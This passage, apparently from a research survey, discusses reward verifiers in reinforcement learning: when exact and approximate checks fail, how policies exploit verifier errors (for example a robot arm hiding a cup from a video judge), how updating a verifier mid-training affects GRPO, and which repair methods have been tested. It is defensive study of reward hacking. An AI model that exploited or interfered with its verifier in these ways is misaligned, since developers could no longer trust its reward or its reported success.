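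An exact check can still stop being useful if the tasks are too easy. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model on real access policies, it was already good at the task, and the exact reward gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps. Such cases call for harder tasks, with the same verifier. An exact check must also be kept separate from the model being trained, so that the model cannot interfere with it.

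Many checks accurately measure something narrower than the goal. A test suite shows whether the tests passed, but not whether the programmer fixed the bug. For such approximate checks, the Qwen team's conclusion is a sensible prediction but doesn't follow in every case, because the policy first has to find an error and get more reward by exploiting it. In the experiments described earlier, some imperfect judges lasted a whole run without that happening. The prediction is strongest for long runs on open-ended tasks, where the policy has the most chances to find an error.

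### What changes when the verifier changes

Updating a verifier changes what the policy is learning to do. If the reward drops after an update, the policy may have become worse or the verifier may have become stricter. Developers can tell these apart by scoring the same saved rollouts with both versions of the verifier.

The same version of the verifier also needs to score every sample in a GRPO group. If the old version gives eight of 16 equally good videos a score of 0.5 and the new version gives the other eight 0.6, GRPO would give the first eight an advantage of −1 and the others +1.

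A repair can also come too late. If the robot's arm hides the cup in all 16 videos by the time the verifier starts rejecting such videos, every video gets zero and the policy learns nothing. Developers would then have to go back to an earlier copy of the policy or add examples of proper grasps.

Updating a verifier can also bring back old errors. Zeng and colleagues' workflow reruns honest solutions during validation but not earlier attacks, though the reviewer is supposed to stop repairs that weaken existing checks. It would be safer to keep both the solutions and the attacks and rerun them after every update.

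None of this catches an error that nobody has found. In their survey of robot verifiers, Wan and colleagues recommend scoring rollouts a second time with a panel of verifiers that the policy has never trained against. They also describe a method in which a policy, a world model and a reward model improve one another over several rounds. An outside check matters even more there, because all three could end up with the same error.

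### Which methods have reached agentic verifiers

Most of these repairs were tested on verifiers with fixed checks.

| Method | Verifier involved | Is that verifier agentic? | Tested in reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-and-repair loop | Test scripts and timing programs | No | No |
| Projected audit correction | A check of two digits | No | Yes, on a 0.5B model |
| Updated behaviour monitor | Software tests and a list of shortcuts | No, but an agent finds new shortcuts | Yes |
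| Revised project evaluator | An agent that writes and runs tests | Yes | No |

Li and colleagues revised their robot-video agent through 16 development versions on a fixed set of clips before any training against it, so their work belongs with the last row. Nobody has yet reported repairing an agentic verifier while a policy trained against it and then measuring the verifier's false positives.

The methods would also need some changes. Copying a few files to a fresh workspace doesn't suit a verifier that has to inspect the windows and settings an agent left behind, though a snapshot of the whole system might. With robot videos, the policy is already fully separated from the verifier, because it hands over only a clip. The errors are in how the verifier interprets that clip, so the hacker would have to make convincing videos of failed tasks, and people would have to confirm that the robot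 failed.
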